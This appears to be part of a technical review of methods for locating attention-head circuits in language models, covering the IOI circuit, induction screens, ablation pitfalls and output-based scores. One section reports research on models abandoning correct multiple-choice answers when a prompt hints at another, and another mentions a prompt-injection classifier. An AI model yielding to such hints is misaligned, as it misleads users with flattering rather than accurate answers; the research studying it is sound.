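A better test would subtract each head's average within each set, randomly reassign the prompts to the two sets, and record the largest absolute $C_{\text{diff}}$ among all pairs. Repeating this thousands of times would show how large the largest value tends to be by chance. Fields already has the attention patterns for this test and wouldn't need to run the model again. Checking L8H1 on 50 new prompts of each kind would be almost as easy.

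### Indirect correlation

Even a correlation that replicates on new prompts might not reflect a connection between the two heads. If heads A and B each have a correlation of 0.8 with head C and are otherwise unrelated, they will still have a correlation of 0.64 with each other. In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads in layer 7 could be C. They write to the final token before either L8H1 or the name movers compute their attention there, so they could affect both. The common cause could also be something in the prompt, such as its wording or the choice of names.

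Fields recognises this problem and proposes Direct Coupling Analysis, a method used on neurons and protein sequences to separate direct from indirect relationships. In its simplest form, it inverts the covariance matrix of all the variables. With only 50 prompts and 144 heads, that matrix has no inverse, so Fields would need many more prompts or extra assumptions about which connections exist. More prompts would be easy to generate, but the method can correct for head C only if that head is measured, and it can't correct for an unmeasured feature of the prompt.

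*Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) examines connections between heads more directly. It splits a later head's attention scores into contributions from earlier heads and uses these to build a graph for the IOI task. Each edge represents one head's direct effect on another's attention scores, so two heads don't get an edge merely because they respond to the same third head. Applying this method to L8H1 would show whether its output changes where the name mover attends.

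*Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) is the closest later work on the correlation idea, but it doesn't replicate Fields's experiment. It groups heads whose attention statistics vary together over 2,000 examples of 256 tokens each and selects the cleanest group as a candidate circuit. It then ablates the candidate, which Fields's analysis doesn't do, and compares the damage with that from ablating five matched sets of random heads. The candidate counts as a circuit only if ablating it damages the model's behaviour in the predicted direction.

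### Has anyone tested L8H1?

No one appears to have published an ablation of L8H1 in response to Fields's suggestion, or a replication of the experiment on another circuit. Fields's site had no further post on the subject as of 9 April 2026.

However, Wang and colleagues had included L8H1 in their original search. They path-patched every head's direct connection to the name movers' queries, and only the four S-inhibition heads, two of them also in layer 8, significantly reduced the logit difference when patched. They also tested every head's direct effect on the logits at the final token, and L8H1 wasn't among the heads they identified. L8H1 is therefore unlikely to be an important direct input to the name movers' queries. It could still affect their keys or values, or matter only when other heads are missing.

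*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) replaces the outputs of sets of heads at the final token with their outputs from another prompt, and counts a set as sufficient for the behaviour if it scores at least 0.9. No single head in GPT-2 small scored above 0.073, while three of the four S-inhibition heads together reached the threshold. L8H1 is therefore not sufficient by itself, but no head in the known circuit is either, so this result doesn't settle whether L8H1 belongs to the circuit.

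Outside the IOI task, L8H1 seems mainly to attend to prepositions such as "to" and "for" and make the model more likely to predict the same word. Fields's IOI example has "to" before the comma, while the control example has "for". If the IOI and control sets differ in this way more generally, L8H1's attention might differ between them for reasons unrelated to the repeated name.

Ablating L8H1 would take seconds, but it is easy to do incorrectly. In GPT-2, a head's channels must be zeroed before the layer's output matrix mixes all the heads' results together. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares this with zeroing the same channels after the mixing. On a copying task, the incorrectly measured effects had a correlation of only 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two lists of the five most important heads had none in common. The paper also selects heads on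 one set of prompts, measures their effects on another, and compares them with the effects of 1,000 random draws of other heads, including draws matched by layer. For L8H1, this would mean measuring its effect on new IOI prompts and comparing it with the effects of the other non-circuit heads in layer 8.

A weak effect in this test would weaken the case for L8H1 but would not rule it out. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, three established members of the IOI circuit (L10H0, L9H9 and L4H11) look unimportant when patched individually but contribute substantially in pairs with other heads. Excluding L8H1 would therefore also require ablating it together with other heads, starting with the name mover it correlates with and the S-inhibition heads in its own layer.

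## Scores for where a head attends

KL selectivity can show that two heads become sharp on the same prompts, but not which tokens they attend to. To check that with a target-based score, the researcher names the token that a head with a particular job should attend to, such as "Alice" for a name mover, and measures how much weight each head puts on it. Like a sharpness score, this takes only a forward pass, but it also requires a hypothesis about how the circuit works in order to choose the token.

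### Choosing the target

The simplest target is the preceding token. A head's previous-token score is its average weight from each token to the one before it:

$$\text{previous-token score} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_{i,\,i-1}$$

The induction score is the average attention weight from a repeated token to the token that followed its earlier occurrence. In the sequence "A B … A", that is the weight from the second A to B. Earlier work computed the score on repeated strings of random tokens. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a tool from Anthropic for browsing attention heads, instead averages it over ordinary text.

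A retrieval-head score uses the model's output as well as the head's attention. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) hide a sentence in a long document and ask the model to repeat it. A head gets a hit when the model outputs a token from the hidden sentence and the head's largest attention weight is on that same token in the document. The score is the share of the sentence's tokens that are hits, so a head with seven hits on a ten-token sentence scores 0.7.

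For the IOI task, Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, uses a name-mover ratio. At the final token, it compares the weight on the correct name with the larger of the weights on the two occurrences of the repeated name:

$$\text{name-mover ratio} = \frac{A(\text{Alice})}{\max\big(A(\text{first Bob}),\, A(\text{second Bob})\big)}$$

The ratio measures how much a head attends to one name relative to the other, so a head can score high while attending little to both. A head with attention of 0.59 on "Alice", 0.10 on the first "Bob" and 0.05 on the second has a ratio of 5.9. A head with 0.020 on "Alice" and 0.002 on each "Bob" has a higher ratio, 10, even though more than 97% of its attention is on other tokens.

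None of these scores uses the OV part of the head, so a score based on attention to names can select the negative name movers along with the name movers.

Previous-token and induction scores are reasonable to try first on a new model because researchers have found such heads in many models. For a behaviour that nobody has studied, the researcher has to list several possible targets, and each one makes it more likely that an irrelevant head will score well by chance. KL selectivity doesn't require a list of targets, so it can identify a head that nobody had a theory about, as it did with L8H1.

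### The selectivity ratio

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, turns attention to a target into a score with fixed thresholds. The selectivity ratio is the head's weight on the target position divided by a baseline for other positions. One worked case comes from a 51-million-parameter model that Xu trained to recall a codeword from earlier in the text. L0H14 puts 0.228 of its weight on the codeword and 0.003 on an average other position, so its ratio is

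$$\frac{0.228}{0.003} = 76$$

Four heads in that layer have ratios between 42 and 95, and they are the ones that matter most when Xu ablates heads there. The other 12 have ratios between 2 and 18.

Xu's general formula divides by what a uniform pattern would put on each position, which is $1/255$ for one target in a 256-token prompt. With that baseline, no ratio could exceed 255. Yet Xu reports a previous-token ratio of almost 100 million for L3H5 in Pythia 1B, so the reported values must use the measured baseline, as in the example above. If a head puts weight $p$ on the target and spreads the rest evenly over the other $n-1$ tokens, the measured version gives

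$$\text{ratio} = \frac{p\,(n-1)}{1-p}$$

| Weight on the target | Ratio, 15 tokens | Ratio, 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.6 | 28 |
| 0.20 | 3.5 | 64 |
| 0.59 | 20 | 367 |
| 0.99 | 1,386 | 25,245 |

Xu computes ratios for six targets: the induction target, the previous token, an earlier copy of the current token, the first token, the current token itself, and the few tokens shortly before it. A head gets the label of its highest ratio if that ratio is at least 30. A head counts as part of the induction circuit if its induction ratio is at least 50. The threshold for the previous-token circuit is 100.

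On Xu's 256-token prompts, a head scores 50 with about 16% of its weight on the target. On a 15-token IOI prompt, it needs 78% for the same score. A name mover with the average weight of 0.59 on "Alice" would score 20 and fail all three thresholds. The thresholds therefore don't carry over to prompts of a different length.

The baseline also seems to leave out some tokens that receive a lot of attention. In a later test, Xu looked for heads that attend to the current token while the model continues a five-item sequence, such as days of the week. The top head in Pythia 1B was again L3H5, with a ratio of 9.5, although it put only 7% of its weight on the current token and 91% on the previous one. This implies a baseline of about 0.007, far too low to include the previous token in such a short prompt. A high ratio can therefore mean that a head attends more to the target than to the few positions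 in the baseline, while mostly attending elsewhere. Reporting the raw weight next to the ratio would show this.

### Small induction circuits in several models

The screen works well for induction. Xu gave each model 2,000 prompts of 256 random tokens, each containing a pair "A B" and ending with a second A, and counted how often the model's top prediction was B. He selected every head with an induction ratio of at least 50 and set all their outputs to zero at once. As a control, he ablated the same number of other heads from the same layers.

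Three of the models have about a billion parameters active for each token. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers trained on different data. OLMoE 1B-7B is a mixture-of-experts model with seven billion parameters in total, but it sends each token through only a few of its many MLPs.

| Model | Heads selected | Accuracy, intact | Selected heads ablated | Random heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
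| Pythia 410M | 11 of 384 | 3.7% | 0.0% | – |
| Pythia 1B | 3 of 128 | 4.05% | 0.25% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 3 of 256 | 1.00% | 0.05% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4 of 256 | 4.80% | 0.00% | 1.30% |

In Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, the selected heads are clearly more important than their neighbours. The result for OLMoE is weaker because ablating four random heads also removes almost three quarters of its accuracy. Xu suggests that these layers contain other heads with related functions.

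All the intact models do badly on this test. OLMo 1B gets 20 of the 2,000 prompts right, and the ablation reduces that to one. Random guessing among the roughly 9,900 tokens in use would get 0.01% right, so the models do copy sometimes, but the effects are only a few percentage points.

The low baseline also makes the controls unreliable. Xu repeated the random ablation with eight more draws, using the larger sets of heads with induction ratios of at least 10. In Pythia 1B, the original draw had raised accuracy from 4% to 36%. With the new draws, accuracy ranged from 0.65% to 28.3%, and Xu couldn't find a consistent reason. Because removing random heads can raise this model's accuracy many times over or reduce it to nearly zero, a single random control is weak evidence.

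Two further results support the finding. In a 124-million-parameter model with a higher baseline accuracy of 16.1%, ablating any one of three induction heads lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points. At positions in ordinary web text where induction helps, ablating OLMoE's four heads reduced accuracy 7.5 times as much as ablating random heads.

Xu chose the threshold of 50 because ablating all the heads above it in Pythia 410M reduced accuracy to zero. He then applied it unchanged to the three larger models and checked it by ablating heads at five thresholds. The threshold of 50 captured 94% of the largest effect in Pythia 1B, 95% in OLMo and all of it in OLMoE. This suggests that a researcher can calibrate the threshold on one model and use it on similar ones with the same prompts. Because the calibration itself used ablation, the results don't suggest that a researcher could choose the threshold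 from attention patterns alone.

The number of heads the screen finds also depends on how a model's computation is spread across its heads. In OLMo 1B, two heads with ratios above 100 account for nearly the whole effect. In Pythia 1B, lowering the threshold from 50 to 30 adds three heads and reduces accuracy from 0.25% to 0.05%, so some heads in the circuit have ratios just below the original threshold.

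A screen can also miss induction heads if it labels each head only by its highest ratio. L11H14 in Pythia 410M has a ratio of 287 for the first token and 124 for the induction target. Such a screen would label it an attention sink, but ablating it alone halves the model's induction accuracy. Xu therefore selects every head above the induction threshold, whatever its main label. This is especially important in the larger models, where more than half of all heads are labelled as sinks.

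The induction score misses heads earlier in the same circuit. When Xu ablated the eight or nine previous-token heads in each of the three larger models, induction accuracy fell to zero in two models and to 0.3% in OLMoE. In Pythia 1B, none of these heads passed the induction screen. A second screen with the previous-token target finds them, but the researcher has to know that induction depends on such heads. Xu seems to have reused the control figures from the table above, since they are identical here even though the ablated sets are larger and come from different layers.

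### Four tasks in three models

Xu's next study applies the same approach to tasks that need several kinds of head. It covers IOI, Greater-Than, continuing a sequence, and variable binding, in which the model reads where two people live and must then name the city of one of them. For IOI, Xu tested the previous-token and induction heads from the earlier screens, plus the top five heads by the name-mover ratio and the top five S-inhibition candidates. Each S-inhibition candidate had to put at least 0.1 of its attention weight on one occurrence of the repeated name, and at least twice as much there as on the correct name.

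Xu used mean ablation here, with averages over each task's own prompts. The table shows the change in IOI accuracy in percentage points.

| Heads ablated | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name-mover pattern | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition pattern | −33 | −32 | +1 |

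The group of heads whose ablation lowers accuracy the most is different in each model. In Pythia 1B, ablating the five heads with a name-mover attention pattern raised accuracy by 7 points. One of them, L13H1, gives the correct name 20 times as much weight as the repeated one, so judged by attention alone, it would have looked like an ideal name mover.

That 7-point increase isn't strong evidence that the heads hurt accuracy. Removing each of ten random sets of heads from the same layers raised accuracy by 2.7 points on average, with a standard deviation of 4.0, so the increase is about one standard deviation above the control mean. The result more reliably shows that Pythia 1B can solve the task without these five heads.

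The model does need the name-mover heads when other heads are missing. Ablating the S-inhibition group alone caused a 33-point drop, but ablating both groups caused a 53-point drop and reduced the logit difference from 4.00 to −0.47, so the model favored the wrong name on average. This resembles GPT-2 small, where knocking out the main name movers has little effect while the backup heads are working. Xu interprets the name-mover heads as merely reading an answer that earlier heads have already computed. That may be true of the intact model, but the joint ablation shows that the name movers can still affect the answer.

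One of the effects in OLMoE also barely shows in accuracy. Ablating its S-inhibition group changed accuracy by only 1 point but lowered the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95. The model still ranked the correct name first about as often, but by a much smaller margin. The attention pattern did therefore identify heads that affect the model's output, as measured by logit difference.

Xu also states that GPT-2 small can't solve IOI, reporting 13% accuracy and a preference for the correct name in 57% of prompts. Wang and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-2 small preferred the correct name in 99.3% of prompts. Xu probably tested a different model. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu uses "GPT-2 124M" for a network with GPT-2's architecture that was retrained on 10 billion tokens of web text. That model's failure isn't evidence against the original IOI circuit.

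This table gives Xu's main group of heads for each task and model, with the change in accuracy after ablation:

| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Previous-token, −82 | S-inhibition, −32 | Name-mover, −18 |
| Greater-Than | Task-specific, −69 | None (task-specific, −1) | Previous-token, −6 |
| Sequences | Task-specific, −38 | Task-specific, −81 | Previous-token, −58 |
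| Variable binding | Task-specific, +37 | Previous-token, −32 | Previous-token, −38 |

The "task-specific" heads are the five that attend most to the token the task seems to require, such as the starting year in Greater-Than. In Pythia 1B, ablating these five heads lowered performance by 69 points, while ablating random heads did not lower it. The five heads had little else in common. One was an induction head and another was mainly a sink, so sorting heads by their usual function would not have found the group.

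The two large effects on sequences, in Pythia and OLMo, are less impressive than they look, because ablating random heads also lowered scores substantially. Damage to the earliest layers disrupts almost everything the model does, and all five selected heads in OLMo are in layer 0. Ablating five random heads in that layer lowered the score by an average of 57.5 points, with a standard deviation of 18.1. In Pythia, the random ablations lowered it by an average of 21 points, with a standard deviation of 29.5.

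A screen designed for the task clearly found the group of heads whose ablation lowered accuracy most in only three of the 12 cases: OLMo and OLMoE on IOI, and Pythia on Greater-Than. In several others, ablating the previous-token heads lowered accuracy more. General damage to the model doesn't explain this, since in Pythia 1B the ablation that destroys performance on IOI has no effect on Greater-Than.

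The attention pattern that identifies the IOI circuit in one model may not identify it in another. Xu goes further and concludes that no two of the 12 cases share the same main screen at a comparable effect size. That is slightly too strong, since previous-token heads come first on variable binding in both OLMo and OLMoE, with effects of −32 and −38.

### Five outcomes of a screen

Xu sorts the results into five categories:

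| Outcome | Criterion | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Primary cause | Largest drop of any screen, at least 3 times the random control | Name movers in OLMoE on IOI: −18, control −0.5 |
| Secondary cause | Usually at least 10 points and 3 times the control, but another screen causes a larger drop | S-inhibition in Pythia on IOI: −33, control −4.4 |
| Correlate | Heads have the expected attention pattern, but ablation does little | Name movers in Pythia on IOI: +7, control +2.7 |
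| Interferer | Ablation improves accuracy, for the group and for single heads | Task-specific heads in Pythia on variable binding: +37, control −7.6 |
| Null | Effect within about one standard deviation of the control | Task-specific heads in OLMoE on sequences: −2, control −21 |

The categories are useful because they separate several ways a plausible attention pattern can mislead, but their boundaries are not very firm. A correlate and a null look nearly the same, and Pythia's name movers meet both criteria about equally well. Specificity is also unstable when the control is close to zero, because it divides the effect by the control. Xu gives OLMoE's name movers a specificity of 34, but the control of −0.5 has a standard deviation of 5.1, so a few more draws could change that number greatly. The effect's distance from the control, about 3.4 standard deviations, is more informative.

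The only heads that clearly interfere are the variable-binding heads in Pythia 1B. The five heads attended to the correct city, but they gave almost as much weight to the wrong one. Removing all five raised accuracy from 49% to 86%, and removing any one of them raised it by 13 to 23 points. Four of the five were mainly attention sinks. When Xu excluded sinks and ablated the top five remaining heads, accuracy fell by 16 points, as it should if the screen works.

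The same correction would have been a mistake in OLMo. All five of its top variable-binding heads were also labelled as sinks, but ablating them lowered performance by 27 points, while ablating the top five heads that weren't sinks lowered it by less than one. It therefore took ablation to determine whether a sink belonged to the circuit. Xu recommends ablating each selected head individually, because a group can contain both heads that help and heads that interfere.

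### Heads that lose the pattern but keep the function

An attention pattern can also disappear while the head remains important. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) ran the induction screen on training checkpoints of the same three models. The models learned induction early and kept the ability, but the heads with the induction pattern changed. Of all the heads that passed the screen either when induction first appeared or at the end of training, only about a third passed at both points.

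What happened to the heads that dropped out depended on where they attended next. Three heads in Pythia 1B turned into attention sinks. Ablating them had lowered induction accuracy by 10.2 points early in training, but at the end it changed accuracy by only +0.3. OLMoE had heads of both kinds:

| Head in OLMoE | Induction ratio, early | Induction ratio, final | Main target at the end | Change in accuracy | Standard deviations from control |
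|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L10H2 | 59 | 20 | First token | −0.3 | −1.1 |
| L6H1 | 156 | 1 | Earlier copy of the same token | −3.1 | −5.5 |
| L3H15 | 1 or less | 1 or less | Earlier copy of the same token | −3.2 | −5.6 |

The model starts at 4.8% accuracy, so a loss of 3.1 points is about two thirds of the total. L6H1 and L3H15 are each responsible for about that share, but a screen for the induction target would miss both because L6H1 no longer shows any sign of the induction pattern and L3H15 never did.

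Xu explains this by treating the detection of a repeated token as a step in induction. That goes beyond the standard account, in which the induction head finds the right position using information from a previous-token head. A duplicate-token head in layer 3 could plausibly pass the position of the first copy to later heads, but Xu didn't trace the connection. Path patching from L3H15 to the later induction heads would test it. Heads that stay causal in this way appeared in only one model.

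A high induction score identifies heads that copy, but a trained model doesn't necessarily learn a task from examples in its prompt by copying. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 language models. A function-vector head writes a summary of the task that the examples demonstrate, such as "give the opposite word", and researchers identify it by patching its output into other prompts, not by where it attends. Performance with a few examples depended mainly on the function-vector heads, especially in larger models. Many of these heads had been induction heads earlier in training.

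The size of a change in attention isn't a good guide either. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models and measured how much each layer's attention patterns changed. The layers that changed most were generally not the ones where edge attribution patching selected the most components.

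### Heads that read a cue and heads that act on it

An attention score can identify the wrong part of a circuit even when its target is well chosen. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) studies why models abandon a correct answer to a multiple-choice question when the prompt contains a hint such as "I think the answer is B". An obvious hypothesis is that certain heads attend to the suggested letter and carry it to the answer.

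They called a head a reader if, at the position where the answer begins, its largest attention weight was most often on the suggested letter. Separately, they patched heads in the middle layers with their outputs from a prompt without the hint and counted how many answers changed back to the correct one. They called a head a writer if patching it often restored the correct answer but the head mostly attended to tokens other than the suggested letter.

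Patching the best eight heads together restored 69% to 92% of the answers in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, while random sets of eight restored at most 8%. But all the listed readers in Qwen and Gemma, and two of the three in Llama, had almost no effect on their own. Only one reader across the three models was among the eight heads with the largest effects.

A test on the Llama base model gave a similar result. Patching three readers and three writers together restored 53% to 60% of the answers. Patching the writers alone restored almost as many, while patching the readers alone restored 2% to 3%. A screen for attention to the suggested letter would have found the readers but missed the writers, which by definition attend mainly to something else.

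Gupta and colleagues tested whether the readers pass the letter on to the writers, but only in Gemma-2-2b, and their experiment doesn't establish a special route from the readers. Patching three readers restored 17 of 76 answers, but only one when the writers were held at their original values. Patching three random heads from the same layers restored ten answers, but only three with the writers held fixed. The writers evidently pass on information from many heads.

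The readers' attention may partly result from the model's decision. The same letter also appears among the answer options. On prompts with no hint, the readers' largest weight was on a given wrong letter in 22% to 47% of cases when the model was about to choose it, but in only 4% when the model was about to answer correctly. If a head attends to B because earlier layers have determined that the answer will be B, the target-based score will closely track the answer even if the head contributes nothing to it.

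Name-mover ratios have the same weakness. A late head can attend to "Alice" because the S-inhibition heads have steered it away from "Bob", even if its output makes no difference. This may be true of the name-mover heads in the intact Pythia 1B.

### Behaviour outside the chosen prompts

A target that describes a head well on one kind of prompt may cover only a fraction of what the head does. Luger and colleagues studied heads in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 on a wide range of text. One early head was already known to attend from one line break to the previous one, which helps the model track line length. On other text, the same head attends from the second part of a long word to the first, and from the last three digits of a year to the initial "1". A score for line breaks would be correct but would give no reason to expect that ablating the head might also affect how the model reads dates.

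The induction score has the opposite problem. It counts only exact repetition, so it can be low for heads that do something very close to induction. In the middle layers, some heads match tokens that are similar but not identical. One attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", apparently because the words rhyme, and then copies the line break as an ordinary induction head would. Others match a word with its translation or its opposite.

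In some cases, no word would be the right target. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head put 0.87 of its weight on an unremarkable "a" when the current word was "Ivory", from "Ivory Coast". An earlier head had written information about Zambia to that position, and the later head was comparing countries. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. They found the explanation by decomposing the attention score into contributions from the information stored at each position. This requires a trained dictionary of the model's internal features and much more work than reading an attention weight. The researchers didn't ablate the heads, so these cases show how a target-based score can misdescribe attention but don't show how often it selects heads that have no effect.

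## Statistics of what a head writes

A head can attend to the right token and still leave the answer unchanged, because its effect also depends on what it copies from that token and how strongly. The attention pattern doesn't include this information, but the head's output does. Every forward pass computes this output, and even fused kernels that never store the full attention pattern return it.

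### Weighting attention by the size of the values

At position $i$, token $j$ adds $A_{ij} W_O W_V x_j$ to the head's output. The length of this contribution is

$$A_{ij}\,\lVert W_O W_V\, x_j \rVert$$

so a token with a short vector contributes little, however much attention it gets. Kobayashi and colleagues argued for analysing transformers with vector norms in a 2020 paper, *Attention is Not Only a Weight*.

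A head might put 0.90 of its weight on the first token and 0.08 on "Alice". If the first token's value vector has length 0.2 and the value vector for "Alice" has length 10, their contributions have lengths 0.18 and 0.80, so "Alice" supplies most of the output. If both value vectors have length 10, the same attention pattern gives contributions of lengths 9.0 and 0.8, and the first token dominates. Attention sinks often have value vectors close to zero, so a head can write almost nothing by attending to one.

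Adding up these lengths can still mislead, because two long contributions in opposite directions cancel. The length of the head's whole output accounts for this.

### Heads that write almost nothing

Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, looked for heads that a model can do without. They tried six scores, including the average attention to the first token, the entropy of the attention pattern, the length of the value vectors and the length of the head's output (before multiplying by $W_O$). For the entropy score, they took sharp attention as a sign of inactivity, which is the opposite of the idea behind KL selectivity. They also divided each score by the average for the head's layer, which made 12 scores in total.

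For each input, they zeroed every head that a score marked as inactive, so the zeroed heads could differ between questions. They measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The table gives the largest share of heads they could zero while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original.

| Model | First-token attention | Best of the other 11 scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.6% | 17.1% |
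| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 1.5% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.3% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.0% | 9.9% |
| Average of 14 models | 4.6% | 12.2% |

The last column is somewhat too favourable, because it uses the best of 11 scores for each model, chosen after seeing the results. But a single score, the average output length relative to the layer, was the best of all 12 for eight of the 14 models. Its threshold also changes little between datasets. Across three test sets, the threshold needed to mark 15% of the heads in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct ranged from 0.077 to 0.265 for first-token attention, but only from 0.435 to 0.473 for relative output length.

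Output length works here because zeroing a vector that is already close to zero changes almost nothing, so a short output predicts a small effect of zero ablation almost by definition. A long output is much less informative. If a head writes the same long vector on every prompt, mean ablation replaces that vector with itself and has no effect.

Output length is therefore better at excluding heads than at finding a circuit, and it doesn't exclude many. If a threshold safely removed 12% of the heads in GPT-2 small, 127 would remain, and the share belonging to the IOI circuit would rise from 18% to 20%. A researcher would also have to measure the outputs on the task's own prompts. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues cite earlier work on Llama-2-7B in which zeroing a head had no effect on Wikipedia text, where the head was dormant, but could have an effect on code from GitHub.

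### Change in output between two prompt sets

To make output length specific to a task, one can compare prompts that need the circuit with similar prompts that don't. O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, tested this as a baseline for a more elaborate method. They averaged each head's output over the positive prompts and over the negative ones, and ranked the heads by the length of the difference:

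$$d_h = \lVert \bar{h}_{\text{pos}} - \bar{h}_{\text{neg}} \rVert$$

With about 500 examples, the AUC reached roughly 0.80 to 0.85 on both IOI and Greater-Than. The model is again GPT-2 small, and the negative IOI prompts replace the repeated name with a third one, as Fields's control prompts do. The AUC of $\Delta\mathrm{KL}$ for the 26-head circuit is probably about 0.71, so the change in a head's output seems to be a clearly better guide to this circuit than the change in its sharpness. The change in output also does much better than layer number alone, which scores 0.68.

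One likely reason is that a head can attend to a different token and write something different while its attention stays equally sharp. Another is that O'Neill and Bui average the saved outputs over all token positions, so they don't need to know where each head acts.

The baseline isn't reliable on every task. On Python docstring completion, its AUC fell as the number of examples grew. Averaging also obscures output that varies by prompt. If a name mover writes "Alice" on one prompt and "Mary" on the next, the average mixes the two, and only what the head writes on most prompts remains clear.

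Attribution patching starts from a similar difference in outputs but multiplies it by a gradient, so it ignores changes that don't affect the answer, whereas the length $d_h$ counts every change equally.

### Direct logit attribution

A forward pass can also show whether an output points towards the answer. Lieberum and colleagues used a version of this calculation, called direct logit attribution, to choose which parts of Chinchilla to patch. For IOI, a head's direct contribution to the logit difference is

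$$\mathrm{DLA}_h = \frac{1}{s}\,(w_{\text{Alice}} - w_{\text{Bob}})^{\top} h(x)_n$$

where $h(x)_n$ is the head's output at the last position, $w_{\text{Alice}}$ and $w_{\text{Bob}}$ are the directions that the model uses to compute the two names' logits, and $s$ is the factor by which the final layer normalisation divides.

Name movers score high because they write the name they attend to directly into the last position. The sign of the direct contribution also distinguishes them from negative name movers, which can have the same attention pattern but contribute negatively.

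In the toy model with heads A and B, direct logit attribution misses head B's effect. Between the corrupted and clean runs, head A's direct contribution rises by 1.00, which is its true effect. The later name mover's contribution rises by 3.95. Head B caused that entire rise by changing the name mover's query, but its own direct contribution is exactly zero in both runs, even though its gradient score was 0.27.

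In the IOI circuit, 13 of the 26 heads act through later heads. Nine of these write at "went" or the second "Bob", and their output can reach the last position only if a later head carries it there. The other four, the S-inhibition heads, write to the last position, but mainly to steer the name movers. Direct logit attribution should therefore pick out the three name movers and two negative name movers, perhaps some of the eight backup name movers, and little else.

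A component can make a large direct contribution without having a large effect, as the top two components in Chinchilla do. Later components can respond to what a head writes and partly undo it.

### An influence score with small ablation effects

Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) combine direct logit attribution with a measure of how much a head contributes to the residual stream. They studied a DeBERTa model with 12 layers that classifies prompts as benign or as prompt injections, which are attempts to manipulate another model. For head $h$ in layer $k$, the influence score is

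$$S_{k,h} = \Delta_{k,h}\; C_{k,h}\; \alpha_k$$

Here $\Delta_{k,h}$ is the projection of the head's output on the direction from "benign" to "injection", $C_{k,h}$ is the head's share of its layer's attention output, and $\alpha_k$ is the layer's share of the total across layers. The shares come from a proximity measure, which for a component $z$ of a sum $r$ is

$$\max\big(\lVert r \rVert_1 - \lVert z - r \rVert_1,\; 0\big)$$

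If $z$ points in the opposite direction to $r$, its proximity is zero, no matter how long $z$ is. The score may therefore miss heads whose outputs oppose those of the rest of their layer, although direct logit attribution by itself would find them.

They chose the six heads with the highest scores on correctly detected attacks (true positives) and the six with the highest scores on correctly accepted benign prompts (true negatives), then ablated each group. They repeated this using only the projection or only the contribution. The test set had 30,000 prompts, about a third of them attacks. The unmodified model had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.912.

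| Heads chosen on | Criterion | Drop in F1 | Fewer attacks caught | Fewer benign prompts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | Influence score | 0.014 | 257 | −50 |
| True positives | Projection only | 0.009 | 161 | −32 |
| True positives | Contribution only | 0.007 | 117 | −8 |
| True negatives | Influence score | 0.009 | 138 | 9 |
| True negatives | Projection only | 0.015 | 273 | −47 |
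| True negatives | Contribution only | 0.009 | 130 | 8 |

All the drops are between 0.007 and 0.015. The largest loss, 273 attacks, is under 3% of the attacks in the test set. Bouger and colleagues attribute the small effects to redundancy, with other heads compensating for the missing ones. That is plausible, but they didn't ablate six random heads for comparison, so removing almost any six heads might cause similar drops.

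The score also didn't predict what the heads did. Removing the six heads that dominated correct benign decisions by this score eliminated only nine of those decisions but 138 attack detections. Combining the three terms didn't consistently help either, since on true negatives, removing the heads selected by the projection alone did more damage than removing those selected by the combined score.

DeBERTa makes this a difficult test of direct attribution because it normalises the residual stream itself after each attention and MLP block, while GPT-2 normalises only the copy that each block reads. A head's output is therefore rescaled several times before it reaches the classifier, and the projection does not account for any of this rescaling.

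### The participation ratio

In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu uses a statistic that doesn't refer to any answer. It measures how much the content of a head's output varies between prompts. For each of $N$ prompts, we save the head's output at the same position and stack these vectors as the rows of a matrix. The singular values $\sigma_i$ of this matrix measure how strongly the outputs extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The participation ratio is

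$$\mathrm{PR} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

It is 1 if all the outputs lie along one direction and $k$ if they extend equally along $k$ directions. With 90% of the total in one direction and 10% in another, it is 1.4. (Other authors often use the name for a slightly different formula, $1/\sum_i p_i^2$.)

A head that attends to the first token on every prompt writes nearly the same vector each time, so its participation ratio is close to 1. A head that retrieves a different word on each prompt has a much higher ratio. But an essential head may write along only one or two directions, for instance if it only signals whether a name is repeated. The ratio also doesn't depend on the size of the output. Multiplying a head's output by 0.001 would leave its participation ratio unchanged, even though the head would have almost no influence.

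An untrained head can have a high ratio too. In the Pythia models, heads in layer 0 start at about 60, because their random attention mixes many tokens, and fall to between 2 and 30 during training. Xu therefore adds up the ratio over training:

$$I = \sum_t \max(\mathrm{PR}_t - 1,\, 0)\;\Delta \log(\text{tokens}_t)$$

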